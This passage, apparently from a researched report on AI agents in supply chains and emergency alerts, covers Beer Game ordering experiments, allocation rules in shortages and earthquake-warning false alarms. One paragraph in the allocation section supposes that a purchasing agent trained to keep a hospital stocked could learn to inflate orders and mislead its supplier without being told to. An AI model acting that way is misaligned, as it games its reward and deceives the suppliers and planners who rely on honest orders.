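The agents' own errors add to this. If *σ* is the same everywhere, the variance of orders at the *k*th company, with demand fixed, is at least

2*σ*² × (1 + *Γ* + *Γ*² + … + *Γ*ᵏ⁻¹)

The 2 is there because a target that is too high one week makes that week's order bigger and the next week's smaller.

Suppose each company aims for three weeks of demand and gives the latest order a weight of 0.2. *Γ* is then 2.6. If each agent's target varies by one case, the retailer's orders vary by at least 1.4 cases and the factory's by at least 7.5, even though the factory's agent is no more erratic than the retailer's.

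Companies usually try to reduce the bullwhip effect by smoothing their forecasts (lowering *λ*), which brings *Γ* close to 1 and almost stops the growth of swings that come from customers. But even when *Γ* is 1, the variance from the agents' own errors is four times as large at the factory as at the retailer, because each of the four agents adds some. The formulas assume that these errors are independent and that companies can return unwanted stock as a negative order. Neither assumption quite holds in the game, so the numbers illustrate the mechanism but don't predict actual results.

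### Why voting does not help

Engineers often deal with an inconsistent model by asking it the same question many times and taking the most common answer. Long and colleagues tried this with 10 and then 100 answers per order. The spread between runs did not shrink, and extreme orders still occurred. Taking the median instead gave similar results.

Voting removes occasional errors but helps much less when the model is almost evenly divided. If a model would order eight cases 52 per cent of the time and 16 cases 48 per cent of the time, the larger order would still win about a third of the time in votes of 100 answers each. Two identical games could then diverge in the first weeks, leaving the agents with different stocks and backlogs from then on.

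The researchers attribute most of the problem to systematic errors in how the models order, such as overreacting to a backlog or ignoring goods in transit. Voting among several answers does not remove an error they all share, and these errors amplify small differences.

Repeated answers may still help software decide when to ask a person, though the study didn't test this. If the hospital group's agent was given the same records several times and its orders ranged from 500 to 3,000 bags, the software could send the decision to the supply manager. Agreement would be weaker evidence that an order is right, since an agent can make the same mistake every time.

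### Training that makes orders steadier

Long and colleagues changed the model's habits through reinforcement learning, which makes decisions with good results more likely. The model played groups of simulated games with randomly generated demand. The software compared the costs that followed each decision with those that followed the same company's decisions in the same week of the other games in the group. It then reinforced the decisions that led to lower costs.

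In the standard 25-week game, Qwen's average cost fell from $1,585 to $952, and the cost of its worst run fell from $2,847 to $1,353. The spread between runs halved to 13 per cent, and no company ordered 100 cases or more in a week.

These figures come from the version that worked best, which scored each decision by the later costs of the company that made it. The four companies were linked by a single shared model that learned from all their experience. The paper presents this as training on the cost of the whole chain. The researchers did try rewards based on total cost, but those worked less well.

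When each company instead trained a separate model on its own costs, the results were worse than with no training. The researchers conclude that companies need to learn from system-wide information. Their experiment supports the narrower claim that pooling experience helps, but it can't show why. A shared model may learn how one company's orders affect another, or it may benefit from seeing four times as many decisions.

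Either explanation creates a practical difficulty because a hospital group can pool its own hospitals' records, but its suppliers are separate businesses with reasons to keep their costs private.

### A cap on spending

A spending cap needs no training and works with models that a company can't modify. An agent that has run out of beer may order far too much. A fixed budget prevents this, so the next company receives a less exaggerated signal of demand.

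In the 20-week games, a cap cut average costs by 25 per cent for GPT-5 mini, 41 per cent for Llama 4 Maverick and 3 per cent for Qwen. In the longer games, it cut Qwen's average cost by 22 per cent and the cost of its worst run by 45 per cent. It also reduced the spread from 26 to 12 per cent, about as much as training did. Adding the cap to the trained model brought only a small further gain.

These figures probably overstate how well the cap works. In the longer games, the researchers limited each agent's spending to twice the total customer demand, which they knew because they had set it themselves. A real company would have to estimate demand, and the cap would stop very few bad orders if the estimate were too high or block good ones if it were too low.

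The second mistake is worse when demand has really surged. Suppose the hospital group normally uses 1,000 bags of fluid a week and caps the agent at 8,000 bags every four weeks, and then an outbreak triples use to 3,000 a week. An agent that orders exactly what the wards need will reach the cap in the third week, and the group will end the period 4,000 bags short. A total cap also does little to control when the agent orders. A single order for 7,000 bags in the first week would be within the limit but leave only 1,000 for the other three weeks.

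The group could avoid most of this harm by sending orders above the cap to the manager instead of blocking them. She could then check how many bags nurses have used. If use has tripled, the order is justified. Otherwise, the agent may have misread something, or hospitals may be asking for more than they need because they expect rationing. The Beer Game agents could not ask a person, so the study does not show whether escalation would have prevented the worst runs.

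### Who should forecast and who should order

The Beer Game experiments do not settle how much of the job a language model should do. InventoryBench, the set of ordering problems by Baek and colleagues, addresses this in more detail for a single company. Of these problems, 720 use artificial demand and 600 use a year of weekly sales from the clothing company H&M. A score of 1 would mean meeting all demand without any leftover stock.

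The best arrangement overall, in which the model saw the inventory rule's recommendation and placed the order itself, owed its lead to the problems with unreliable deliveries. In those, each order took one, two or three periods to arrive or, a quarter of the time, never came. With reliable deliveries, it was better for the model to forecast and the rule to order. These are the scores for Gemini 3 Flash:

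| | Artificial demand, reliable deliveries | H&M sales, reliable deliveries | All demand, unreliable deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule alone | 0.677 | 0.486 | 0.154 |
| Model alone | 0.630 | 0.488 | 0.353 |
| Model forecasts, rule orders | **0.709** | **0.537** | 0.218 |
| Rule recommends, model orders | 0.689 | 0.525 | **0.385** |

The rule failed when deliveries were unreliable because it counted lost orders as still in transit. For one H&M top, it counted 936 units in stock or in transit and recommended ordering nothing. The model inferred that several shipments had never arrived, estimated the true figure at 390 and ordered 210 more.

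When the model only forecast, it could give the rule estimates of longer delays or higher demand, but it could not directly remove a lost shipment from the stock record. A system could let the model, or a simple check for overdue deliveries, correct that record before the rule calculates the order. This might combine the best features of both arrangements, but Baek and colleagues did not test it.

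A language model that forecasts demand can mistake a random spike for a lasting increase. In one problem, demand varied randomly around 100 units a period. After a single period of 145, the model classified this as a lasting increase and forecast 145 to 150 for the next period. Demand over the next five periods was 115, 89, 102, 73 and 63. When demand was stable, the rule alone scored highest.

A stronger reason to let a formula place the final order is that the models hardly responded to costs. In some problems a missed sale cost as much as holding an unsold unit for one period, and in others it cost 19 times as much, so a good ordering method should hold more stock in the second case. The share of periods with stock left over rose from 47 per cent in the first case to 60 per cent in the second under the rule, but only from 74 to 76 per cent under the model alone. The model therefore held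 too much when stock was expensive and barely increased it when shortages were expensive. This matches the experiments in which models kept answering questions as the penalty for mistakes rose.

Results also varied by model. Grok 4.1 Fast showed much the same pattern as Gemini, but GPT-5 Mini scored about 0.46 in all three arrangements, against 0.445 for the rule alone, apparently because it tended to ignore the rule's recommendations. All three models are small and fast, and were not the strongest available in late 2026.

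For the hospital group, these results favour a model that reads emails and forecasts demand, a formula that turns the forecast into an order, and a separate check for lost deliveries. This design could also reduce agent bullwhip, because the formula always gives the same order for the same forecast and stock. But the forecasts could still vary between runs. No participant in InventoryBench supplied another, so the benchmark could not measure how this variation spreads.

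### What a person adds

In the classroom experiment, Baek and colleagues asked whether a person should make the final decision. Every participant received a recommendation, and even the group that the paper treats as "human-only" saw the rule's advice. The experiment therefore did not measure how well people perform alone.

| | No person | Person makes the final order |
|---|---|---|
| Rule's recommendation | 0.376 | 0.466 |
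| Rule's and model's recommendations | 0.482 | 0.534 |

People improved the results in both rows, but by less when the model was already involved. A likely reason is that people and models detect similar problems, though they differ enough that participants still caught some of the model's mistakes. Participants changed the model's orders most after sudden jumps in demand, before seasonal changes, and when the model had not detected that shipments had disappeared.

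The benefit also varied by product. For each of the three products, the researchers compared people who had the model's help with the better of a person alone and the model alone. The gain was clear for one product and statistically indistinguishable from zero for the other two.

They also estimated the minimum share of people who benefited, though nobody played the same product both with and without the model. If 70 per cent of people score below some level without the model and only 10 per cent do with it, at least 60 per cent must have gained. By this method, the minimum share was 60 per cent for one product and 30 and 36 per cent for the others. Each group had only about 20 people, so a gap of 20 points can easily arise by chance, and the two lower figures are weak evidence.

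Baek and colleagues cite an older study of demand forecasts at four companies, in which people's small adjustments tended to reduce accuracy and their larger ones tended to improve it. A supply manager who can't review every order should therefore accept those she would change only slightly and focus on those where she knows something important that the agent doesn't, such as the opening of a new ward.

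### Testing an agent on real orders

Simulation results are only a starting point for a company with real suppliers. In late 2024, Jannelli, Schöpf and colleagues wrote in *Agentic LLMs in the Supply Chain* that systems of several language-model agents had not yet reached industrial use in supply chains. They attributed the failure of earlier software agents partly to the cost of adapting them to each task and connecting them across companies. Walmart's claim of savings from Self-Healing Inventory is more recent, but it concerns moving surplus stock and does not show how consistent the system's decisions are.

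A company can measure that consistency before it lets an agent order anything. The hospital group could give the agent the same week of past records 30 times and compare the orders. It should then continue each run through several simulated months, feeding every order back into the stock figures, because the agent may be consistent in the first week but not in the twentieth. The group should judge the agent by its worst runs as well as its average, and repeat the test with a sudden surge in demand to see whether the spending cap blocks orders that the wards need.

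## Allocation in a shortage: fixed rules and value judgements

When suppliers run short of fluid, an agent dividing the stock has to forecast how much each hospital will need before the next delivery. Even with a perfect forecast, it still has to decide who should go without, which is a value judgement. People can check the forecast afterwards by looking at which hospitals ran out, but no record can show whether a dialysis patient should have come before a surgical one.

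A single recommendation combines a forecast of patient numbers with a rule about which patients get priority. If the agent proposes sending 276 bags to one hospital, the supply manager can't tell whether it predicts more patients there or gives those patients a higher priority. She needs to see the forecast and the priority rule separately, because she might accept one and reject the other.

### Three ways to divide 600 bags

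Suppose three hospitals request 1,000 bags of fluid and the group has 600. Doctors at each hospital have estimated how many bags they need for patients who would be in danger without the fluid.

| | North | Central | South |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bags requested | 500 | 300 | 200 |
| Urgent need | 100 | 270 | 130 |
| **Equal shares** | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| **Proportional shares** | 300 | 180 | 120 |
| **Urgent need first** | 180 | 276 | 144 |

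Under proportional shares, every hospital gets 60 per cent of its request. In the last row, the group first supplies the 500 urgent bags, then divides the other 100 in proportion to what remains of each request.

Equal shares leave Central 70 bags short of its urgent need, while South gets everything it asked for. Proportional shares leave Central 90 bags short and South 10 short, while North gets three times its urgent need. Putting urgent need first protects every patient in danger, but North gets only 36 per cent of its request and will probably have to postpone the most operations.

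A better forecast would improve the first two rows of the table, but it wouldn't show which of the other three to use. The row for urgent need also contains a value judgement, because somebody has to decide whether a cancer operation that could wait two weeks counts as urgent. If urgent need alone exceeded 600 bags, the group would need another rule. *Lottery or Triage?* cites an expert panel's advice from the COVID-19 pandemic to choose among patients with similar prognoses at random rather than by order of arrival.

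### Why proportional shares reward inflated orders

Proportional shares give each hospital a reason to exaggerate its request, even though the rule looks neutral. If South asks for 400 bags instead of 200, total requests rise to 1,200 and every hospital gets half of what it asked for. South then receives the 200 bags it wanted, 80 more than before. North loses 50 and Central loses 30.

Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997), in *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain*, proved that inflating orders is rational when supply may fall short. In their model, identical retailers order from a manufacturer whose output is uncertain. If the orders exceed the output, each retailer gets a share in proportion to its order. When every retailer chooses the best order for itself, given what the others order, they all order more than they would if supply were unlimited. The risk of being stuck with excess stock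 if output turns out to be sufficient limits how much they exaggerate. Free returns and easy cancellation weaken that limit. When everyone knows that supply will fall short, the limit can disappear, and almost any order can then make sense.

The proof assumes that buyers reason perfectly about each other. *Cognitive Hierarchy in Capacity Allocation Games* instead models buyers who differ in how well they reason strategically, and still predicts that orders rise as the supplier's capacity shrinks.

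If all three hospitals double their requests, they still receive 300, 180 and 120 bags, but the requests now total 2,000. An agent that learns demand from orders would conclude that the hospitals are 1,400 bags short, when the real gap is 400. It might buy far too much, and when supplies recover and the hospitals cancel their extra orders, it would mistake the cancellations for a collapse in demand. Such inflated orders are one cause of the bullwhip effect. Lee and colleagues warn that a supplier may learn little about demand from orders placed during rationing, or even be misled by them.

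A purchasing agent could also learn to exaggerate its orders without anyone instructing it to mislead the supplier. If its training rewards it for keeping one hospital in stock, and larger orders have brought more bags in past shortages, it will tend to place larger orders.

Equal shares remove the incentive to exaggerate. South already gets its full 200 bags, and North can't get more than 200 by asking for 1,000. But equal shares left Central 70 bags short of its urgent need. Lariviere and Cachon (1999), in *Capacity Choice and Allocation*, found a similar conflict among retailers. Some allocation rules lead retailers to order exactly what they need, but no such rule maximises their total profit. Putting urgent need first doesn't prevent exaggeration, because a hospital can exaggerate its urgent need as easily as its total order.

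Another remedy is to base shares on past sales, as General Motors did with its dealers and Hewlett-Packard did with fast-selling products. A buyer can't change last year's sales once a shortage begins, but it can prepare for the next shortage. Cachon and Lariviere point out in *Capacity Allocation Using Past Sales* that under this rule, which is common in the car trade, today's sales affect tomorrow's allocation. A hospital that learned to use less fluid would therefore get a smaller share in the next shortage.

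Suppliers can also limit how far buyers may change their orders. In one type of contract that Lee and colleagues describe, a buyer sends a forecast 18 weeks before delivery, may change it by up to 30 per cent four weeks later, and by up to 15 per cent four weeks after that, when the quantity becomes binding. These limits discourage buyers from exaggerating their needs, but also prevent a hospital from raising its order beyond them in response to an outbreak.

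For the hospital group's own stock, its agent can check how many bags nurses used instead of relying on requests. This is harder for a supplier that serves competing companies, because it often can't see their usage figures.

### Stanford's vaccine formula

In December 2020, Stanford Medicine used a formula to rank staff for its first 5,000 doses of COVID-19 vaccine. According to a letter from the chief residents, only seven of more than 1,300 residents and fellows were on the list. Residents and fellows are doctors in training, and many were treating COVID-19 patients every day. The letter also said the list included senior faculty who had worked from home since March.

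*3 lessons learned from issues with Stanford's vaccine distribution algorithm* (Ross and Brodwin, 2020) reports that people wrote the formula's rules and that it did not use machine learning. The formula was therefore not an AI model in the usual sense. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, files the case under machine learning, although it describes the formula as rules-based.

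Each employee received a score between 0 and 3.48 based on age, job and state health guidelines. Government Technology's *Stanford Vaccine Algorithm Left Frontline Workers at Back of Line* explains that the age points went to people who were 65 and older or 25 and younger. Most medical residents got none, because they have already finished medical school and fall between those ages. The job points depended partly on how common COVID-19 was in a person's job and department. Residents were at a disadvantage on these points too. New Hampshire Public Radio's *Stanford Apologizes After Vaccine Allocation Leaves Out Nearly All Medical Residents* (2020) cites a chief resident's email saying that the formula used people's work location, and that residents apparently had none assigned.

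Some of this reflects a choice of values. A hospital that mainly wants to prevent deaths will favour older staff, while one that mainly wants to prevent infections will favour staff who meet infected patients. But the formula also relied on inaccurate information about exposure. Ross and Brodwin give the example of a 68-year-old clinician who was highly exposed on paper, because the job normally involves seeing patients in person, but who was now seeing them by video and had hardly any exposure. Neither goal justifies putting someone at little risk of infection ahead of a resident on a COVID-19 ward.

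People looked at the results before the vaccinations began, but accounts differ on why that didn't help. The chief residents wrote that leaders had known of the error since Tuesday 15 December and chose not to revise the list. Stanford's chief medical officer, Niraj Sehgal, told the student newspaper that the lists were drafts for review which "became published and interpreted as final", and that corrections began on Thursday morning. He declined to say whether leaders had known of an error in the formula. In their apology on Friday, after residents protested outside the hospital, the leaders accepted that they should have acted faster. Automation bias may have played a part, but none of these accounts establishes that it did.

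The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Medicine tosses original algorithm, allocates more vaccines to front-line residents* (2020) cites Mary Leonard, who chaired the paediatrics department. She wrote that most residents were within the first 10,000 doses, but that leaders had not realised almost none would be within the first 5,000. A reviewer who checked the ranking against the larger number could have found it reasonable. The reviewers needed to count how many people in each type of job would be vaccinated with the doses actually available.

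They also needed someone to notice that the count was absurd. A resident told NPR that people had reviewed the results several times, but that no chief resident or department head had taken part in the decision. Andrew Beam, a Harvard researcher, suggested to Ross and Brodwin that Stanford could have emailed the tool to staff and asked them to enter their age, job and level of training, which would have revealed the fault quickly.

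Stanford then asked departments to list their highest-risk staff, and by Monday night more than 600 residents and fellows had received the vaccine. But abandoning a bad rule did not immediately produce a fair allocation. One resident described Friday as a free-for-all in which people queued until the doses ran out.

The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) did better by having people make the value judgement and leaving only the remaining choice to a mechanical process. A group that included doctors, administrators and ethicists decided that everyone working in high-risk areas, including cleaners, belonged in the same priority group. One surgical fellow was then chosen from the eligible staff by lottery.

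### Rationing fluid after Hurricane Helene

A real shortage of intravenous fluid, similar to the invented one, began in late September 2024, when Hurricane Helene damaged a factory in North Carolina that supplied about 60 per cent of the fluid used in the United States. People at the manufacturer, Baxter, and in hospitals decided how to share what was left. The published accounts mention dashboards and alerts in patient records, but no AI model that allocated fluid.

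*The impact on healthcare facilities of the 2024 IV fluids shortage* (Gorgens, Alshadad and colleagues, 2026) reports that Baxter divided its reduced output among hospitals according to their past orders and medical necessity. Hospitals could not inflate their past orders after the storm hit, but the rule probably favoured those that had been using fluid freely.

Each hospital then had to choose which patients would receive fluid. Gorgens and colleagues received survey replies from 17 of the roughly 200 members of a national task force on critical care, so the results may not be typical. Eleven worked at hospitals that had restricted who could receive fluid, and 14 reported that patients in shock, a life-threatening drop in blood flow, still received it. Five hospitals cancelled non-urgent operations, but none cancelled urgent ones.

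*Resource management and clinical outcomes during a national intravenous fluid shortage* (Johnson, Fox and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed record of the response at the University of Utah Hospital. Staff removed preselected fluid orders from the hospital's software, lowered the standard drip rate for women in labour, and stopped running fluids during low-risk cataract surgery. From 8 October, an alert also appeared when a doctor ordered fluid for a patient who could eat and drink, or ordered it at a very slow rate.

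Seven weeks later, the hospital exempted intensive-care patients and some standard treatments from the alert, including the treatment for diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. One hospital worker in the survey by Gorgens and colleagues said that staff often dismissed a similar alert, especially in intensive care. A rule that makes sense on most wards can be a nuisance where patients are sickest, and the people who wrote it may not learn this until staff have used it for a while.

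At Utah, the average number of bags per admission fell from 5.5 to 3.5, after adjusting for differences between patients. Deaths and transfers to intensive care did not change significantly, but the odds of acute kidney injury rose by about 10 per cent. The study compared one hospital before and after the changes, so other things may have affected the results.

The fall matters for any allocation rule based on requests or past orders. If a hospital can manage with a third less fluid, its usual orders overstated what its patients needed, even though nobody was exaggerating. But *Post-hurricane fluid conservation measures fail to reduce IV fluid use* reports that similar guidelines did not reduce use among critically ill children. An agent that cut every ward's supply by a third would do little harm on some wards and a great deal on others.

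### Money released by a forecast

Humanitarian agencies usually raise money after a disaster, when people have already lost food, animals and homes. Under anticipatory funding, donors and agencies agree beforehand on the forecast level that triggers payment, the amount, and how to spend it. If the forecast passes that level, the money goes out without a new decision about whether the situation is serious enough.

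The United Nations' emergency fund used this method in Bangladesh in July 2020, before floods along the Jamuna river. Under the plan, preparations started when a forecast about ten days ahead gave a more than 50 per cent chance of a severe flood. Aid distribution started when a forecast about five days ahead showed water well above the official danger level. The forecasts came from river and weather models, not from a language model. The fund provided about $5.2 million, and the World Food Programme used part of it to send about $53 each to some 23,000 households.

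*Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2021) found that households that received cash were 36 per cent less likely to go a day without eating during the flood. Three months later, adults and children in those households were still eating better. The study wasn't a randomised trial, so other differences between households may explain part of the gap. It mainly compared households that got cash with those that got none, so it provides less evidence on how much better early money is than the same sum a month later.

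A trigger can release aid when no flood follows, or fail to release it before a flood. Suppose that early action costs $1 million and would prevent $3 million of losses if a flood came. Acting early saves money on average when the chance of a flood is above one in three. At exactly one in three, no flood would follow two out of three payments. Donors have to accept this when they set the trigger, or they will be tempted to abandon the scheme after the first false alarm. The type of aid also matters, because a poor family can use cash even if the river stays low, while an unnecessary evacuation of livestock is mostly waste.

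A high trigger will miss some floods. If the trigger is 50 per cent and the forecast never gets above 45, no money goes out, even if the flood comes. The same happens when a different river floods, or when the water rises too fast for a five-day forecast. The agencies therefore still need money for ordinary relief afterwards. With two triggers, they can make the cheap preparations while the forecast is uncertain and leave the expensive steps for later.

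The forecast determines only when to pay, so somebody still has to choose which households get the money. A quick payment method can exclude some households by accident. Paying by mobile phone, for example, leaves out families without an account.

The hospital group could use a similar trigger to release an emergency budget for a second supplier, because a false trigger would leave it with spare fluid it could use later. Declaring a shortage should still require the manager's approval.

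### Settling values beforehand

The best argument for settling values in advance is that people can discuss them before they know who will lose. Once Central has run out of fluid, the directors of all three hospitals will have strong views about priority. A written rule also gives the same answer at any hour, and people can test it on old records, a test Stanford's formula would have failed. *Exploring the roles of trust and social group preference* adds a practical reason for automating the ranking that follows, which is that people find it harder to rank everyone by hand as the rule takes more facts into account.

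Even when people agree on principles, they can go wrong in turning them into detailed rules. *Errors in Converting Principles to Protocols* (Parker, Persad and Peek, 2022) examines the federal advice on allocating COVID-19 vaccines in the United States. The advisers had agreed to maximise benefits, promote justice and reduce health inequities. Parker and colleagues argue that the detailed protocol then broke those principles, for example by giving priority to too broad a range of health workers and by using an age of 75 or over as the only sign of high risk. They blame the lack of a framework for handling trade-offs between the principles. Software needs those trade-offs spelled out, because an instruction to "promote justice" doesn't specify how to divide 600 bags of fluid.

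Mathematics can show what a set of principles implies. *Ethical allocation of scarce vaccine doses* (Alós-Ferrer, García-Segarra and Ginés-Vilar, 2022) starts from a list of fairness conditions and proves that only one rationing method satisfies all of them. Anyone who accepts the conditions therefore has to accept the method, though people can still disagree about the conditions.

The main objection to a fixed rule is that the people who write it can't foresee every case. Stanford's formula used a person's job to estimate exposure after the pandemic had changed what many jobs involved. Utah's alert needed exceptions that its designers had left out. If a rule for the hospital group ranks patients by diagnosis, it may leave out a rare condition, and an agent that follows the rule exactly will then give nothing to a patient who has that condition and can't take fluid by mouth.

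This is a good reason to let people make exceptions, but a weak one for leaving the whole allocation to judgement on the day. People under pressure also make unfair choices, and nobody can test those choices beforehand. Checking the exceptions is the harder problem. When Swedish dispatchers overruled a model's estimate of which patient was sickest, researchers could compare both choices with the patients' vital signs. If the supply manager decides that a child should come before an older patient, no measurement will show whether she was right, so the group can only examine her reasons.

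She should therefore record her reasons each time she departs from the rule, and someone outside her department should read them. If she keeps making the same exception, the group should either write it into the rule or tell her to stop.

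## False alarms and missed warnings to the public

A family can still use cash that arrives before a flood that never comes, but a false public alert has no such second use.

Software sends some public alerts by itself because the danger will arrive within seconds. An official must release other alerts. Both arrangements have produced false alarms and missed warnings.

### From the first wave to the phone

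An earthquake sends out two main kinds of wave. P-waves travel faster and are less likely to cause damage. The stronger S-waves follow at about 3 to 3.5 kilometres a second, according to Simon (2026), in *The smartphone system that detected seismic activity and saved lives in Venezuela*. Electronic signals travel far faster than either, so sensors near where an earthquake starts can trigger a warning to people further away before the S-waves reach them. The system detects an earthquake that has already begun rather than predicting one.

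*Exploring end-to-end earthquake early warning performance in large earthquakes* (Marcou, Lux and colleagues, 2025) describes how one algorithm, EPIC, works. EPIC uses sensor readings and formulas, not a language model, and is part of ShakeAlert, the US Geological Survey (USGS) warning system for the West Coast. It waits until at least four seismic stations have detected a wave, then estimates where the earthquake began and its magnitude, or overall size. The magnitude estimate uses up to four seconds of data from each station. Formulas then predict the intensity, or how strongly the ground will shake, at each place. On the scale that seismologists use, 3 is weak shaking that many people miss and 5 is moderate. The system alerts everyone in the area where the predicted intensity passes a set threshold, and it updates the area as more data arrive.

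A person's warning time is what remains after two delays:

warning time = arrival of the S-wave − time to issue the alert − time to deliver it

Suppose someone is 70 kilometres from where an earthquake starts. S-waves travelling at 3.5 kilometres a second reach them after 20 seconds. If the system issues the alert after five seconds and delivery takes another three, the person gets 12 seconds of warning. Anyone within 28 kilometres gets no warning, although the shaking is usually worst there.

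If a seismologist has to approve the alert and takes 15 seconds to study the readings, the alert reaches phones after 23 seconds. By then the S-waves have travelled about 80 kilometres. The area with no warning is then about eight times as large, and the person 70 kilometres away gets the alert three seconds after the shaking starts. In the terms of the escalation rule, waiting loses nearly all of the alert's value. People can therefore set the rules beforehand and correct mistakes afterwards, but they can't approve each alert.

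Delivery also takes time. Marcou and colleagues found that MyShake, an app that passes on ShakeAlert's warnings, took longer to deliver them as the number of recipients grew.

### An earthquake that never happened

At 8:07 a.m. on 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert reported a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that had not happened. USGS's *Post-ShakeAlert® Message Summary* (2025), an automatic report, predicted that S-waves would reach Carson City about seven seconds after the message and Reno after about 12. KSL's *USGS says Nevada quake report was false, blaming automatic system's error* reports that phones in the San Francisco Bay Area, some 180 miles away, buzzed with an instruction to drop, cover and hold on. A USGS geophysicist said that, to his knowledge, the system had never sent a false alert like this one before. In earlier cases it had exaggerated a real earthquake, and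 the seismologist on duty had corrected the figures.

USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026), published on 13 January, gives a preliminary explanation. ShakeAlert's processing centre misidentified data from five seismometers near the border between California and Nevada as an earthquake. Three of the stations produced false readings because of a communications fault between Reno and the processing centres. A fourth had a faulty seismometer, and the fifth, in a city, had picked up local noise, which is common. The software's safeguards against such signals were insufficient.

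Agreement among five stations is strong evidence only if they are unlikely to go wrong together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each station has a one in 1,000 chance of a false reading in a given minute. If the stations fail independently, the chance that all five are wrong at once is one in a million billion. If three of them share a data link that also has a one in 1,000 chance of failing, a fault in the link and in each of the other two stations is enough to corrupt all five readings. The chance of that is one in a billion, which is a million times higher. With EPIC's minimum of four stations, faults in the link and one other station would be enough.

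One remedy would be to count all stations on a shared link as one. Another would be to check whether other nearby stations recorded nothing, since a real magnitude 5.9 earthquake would shake them too. The first remedy could slow detection of real earthquakes where stations are sparse. When Marcou and colleagues replayed two Turkish earthquakes through EPIC, the first alert took 4.6 seconds where stations were dense and 10.4 seconds where they were sparse. USGS says it is changing how the software handles false triggers while keeping detection extremely fast.

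The hospital agent could make the same mistake. If three suppliers email about a coming shortage after reading the same news report, the agent has only one piece of evidence.

SFist's *Another Technical Glitch Caused False Earthquake Alerts to Go Out* (2026) cites a statement by Christie Rowe, director of the Nevada Seismological Laboratory, that a faulty power system at one station was probably to blame. A power failure could have caused the communications fault, but the USGS account doesn't mention one. SFist also reports that in March 2026 the USGS detection system listed several more earthquakes that had not happened, with magnitudes between 3.2 and 3.8. These did not set off loud alarms on phones.

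The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1303* lists ShakeAlert as an AI system. The USGS account describes faulty data and inadequate safeguards but does not mention an AI model.

### Underestimating a disaster

On 6 February 2023, two earthquakes struck south-east Turkey and killed more than 55,000 people. Google's Android Earthquake Alerts, which uses the motion sensors in people's phones, was running at the time. When a stationary phone detects shaking, it sends a signal and its rough location to a server, which combines signals from many phones to determine whether an earthquake is happening and how large it is (Stogaitis, 2025, *Android Earthquake Alerts*).

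Google sends a "Be Aware" alert for light shaking and a "Take Action" alert for stronger shaking. The "Take Action" alert fills the screen and sounds a loud alarm even if the phone is set to Do Not Disturb. The first earthquake struck at 04:17, when only a "Take Action" alert would have woken people.

BBC's *Google failed to warn 10 million of Turkey earthquake severity* reports that Google sent 469 Take Action alerts for the first earthquake, while about half a million people received the quieter Be Aware alert. The system had estimated a magnitude of 4.5 to 4.9, but the actual magnitude was 7.8. Because the scale is logarithmic, the earthquake released more than 20,000 times as much energy as one of magnitude 4.9. The system also underestimated the second earthquake, for which it sent 8,158 Take Action alerts and nearly four million Be Aware alerts.

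Google's researchers described the failure in *Science* more than two years later. According to Neowin's *Google's Android earthquake alerts missed key warnings in Turkey's deadly quakes*, the algorithm had tracked each earthquake for only ten seconds, but very large earthquakes take longer to develop. Some phones also gave noisy readings. The researchers extended the tracking period to 30 seconds, chose phones more selectively, and stopped Be Aware alerts from making phones vibrate, because vibration makes a phone's readings of ground motion less accurate.

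They then ran the recorded data through the new algorithm. It estimated a magnitude of 4.6 after 6.3 seconds and 7.4 after 24 seconds, and it would have sent Take Action alerts to ten million phones with up to 35 seconds' warning. This is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than a test on a new earthquake would be, because the researchers already knew this earthquake's magnitude when they changed the algorithm. In the replay, the S-waves would still have travelled about 80 kilometres before the estimate reached 7.4.

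Other systems might have done better that morning. *Smartphones enabled up to 58 s strong-shaking warning* reports that Earthquake Network, an app that people have to install, gave up to 58 seconds of warning. In the EPIC replay, the estimated magnitude never rose above 6.7, which was also far too low. Some places with damaging shaking would still have had up to 20 seconds of warning if the system had alerted everyone likely to feel an intensity of 3 or 4. A low alert threshold can make up for a magnitude estimate that is too small, but it also means alerting many people who will barely feel the earthquake.

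### Later tests of the phone network

A magnitude 6.2 earthquake near Istanbul in April 2025 tested the revised system. In *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts*, Mousavi, Robertson and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for Google, calculate that 90 per cent of people in the area where shaking was at least weak could have received a timely Be Aware alert, with a median warning of 56 seconds.

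The louder alert, Take Action, failed almost completely. About eight million people experienced shaking of intensity 5 or more, but only 117,000 of them could have received this alert. It would have arrived 7 to 18 seconds after that shaking had reached them. The system's final magnitude estimate was about 6.04, only slightly too low, but the earthquake began under the sea and the system's area for the louder alert hardly reached the coast. Most of these people had already received the quieter Be Aware alert. Many of them may have noticed it at 12:49 in the afternoon, but far fewer would have at four in the morning.

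The 90 per cent figure counts residents as covered if they were in the right area, even if they had no connected Android phone. The area had about 36 million residents, but the alerts went to about 16 million phones. Of the 67,056 people who answered Google's survey, 50.5 per cent reported that the alert came before the shaking, 26.9 per cent during it and 22.6 per cent afterwards. These percentages are also inexact, because respondents chose to take part and may have misremembered the order of events.

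In June 2026, earthquakes of magnitude 7.2 and 7.5 in Venezuela killed more than 2,000 people. Simon reports that Google's system sent 11.4 million alerts, including 1.4 million of the most urgent kind. That is a large improvement on 469, although the two disasters differed in many ways. Simon also reports that the alerts saved perhaps several hundred people, but does not explain how this was estimated. The article is based on an interview with Mousavi, who helped develop the system.

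First estimates of an earthquake's magnitude can be too low or too high. *ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System performance* reports that EPIC's first estimate for a magnitude 7.0 earthquake off California in December 2024 was 5.6, after 15 seconds. In June 2026, ShakeAlert overestimated a magnitude 5.6 earthquake in Mendocino County. People in California received alerts (CBS News, *Northern California 5.6 magnitude earthquake prompts ShakeAlerts for over 1 million people*, 2026), and the warning area extended as far as Reno, more than 180 miles away (Palma, *Unexpected earthquake alert reached Northern Nevadans*, 2026). Rowe told Palma that she would rather get an alert and feel nothing than have the system make the warning area too small.

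### The missile alert in Hawaii

When the danger is minutes or hours away, a person usually decides whether to send the alert. On 13 January 2018, during a drill at Hawaii's emergency agency, a warning officer sent a false alert about an incoming ballistic missile to phones, radios and televisions across the state. The message told people to seek shelter and said it was not a drill. No AI model was involved.

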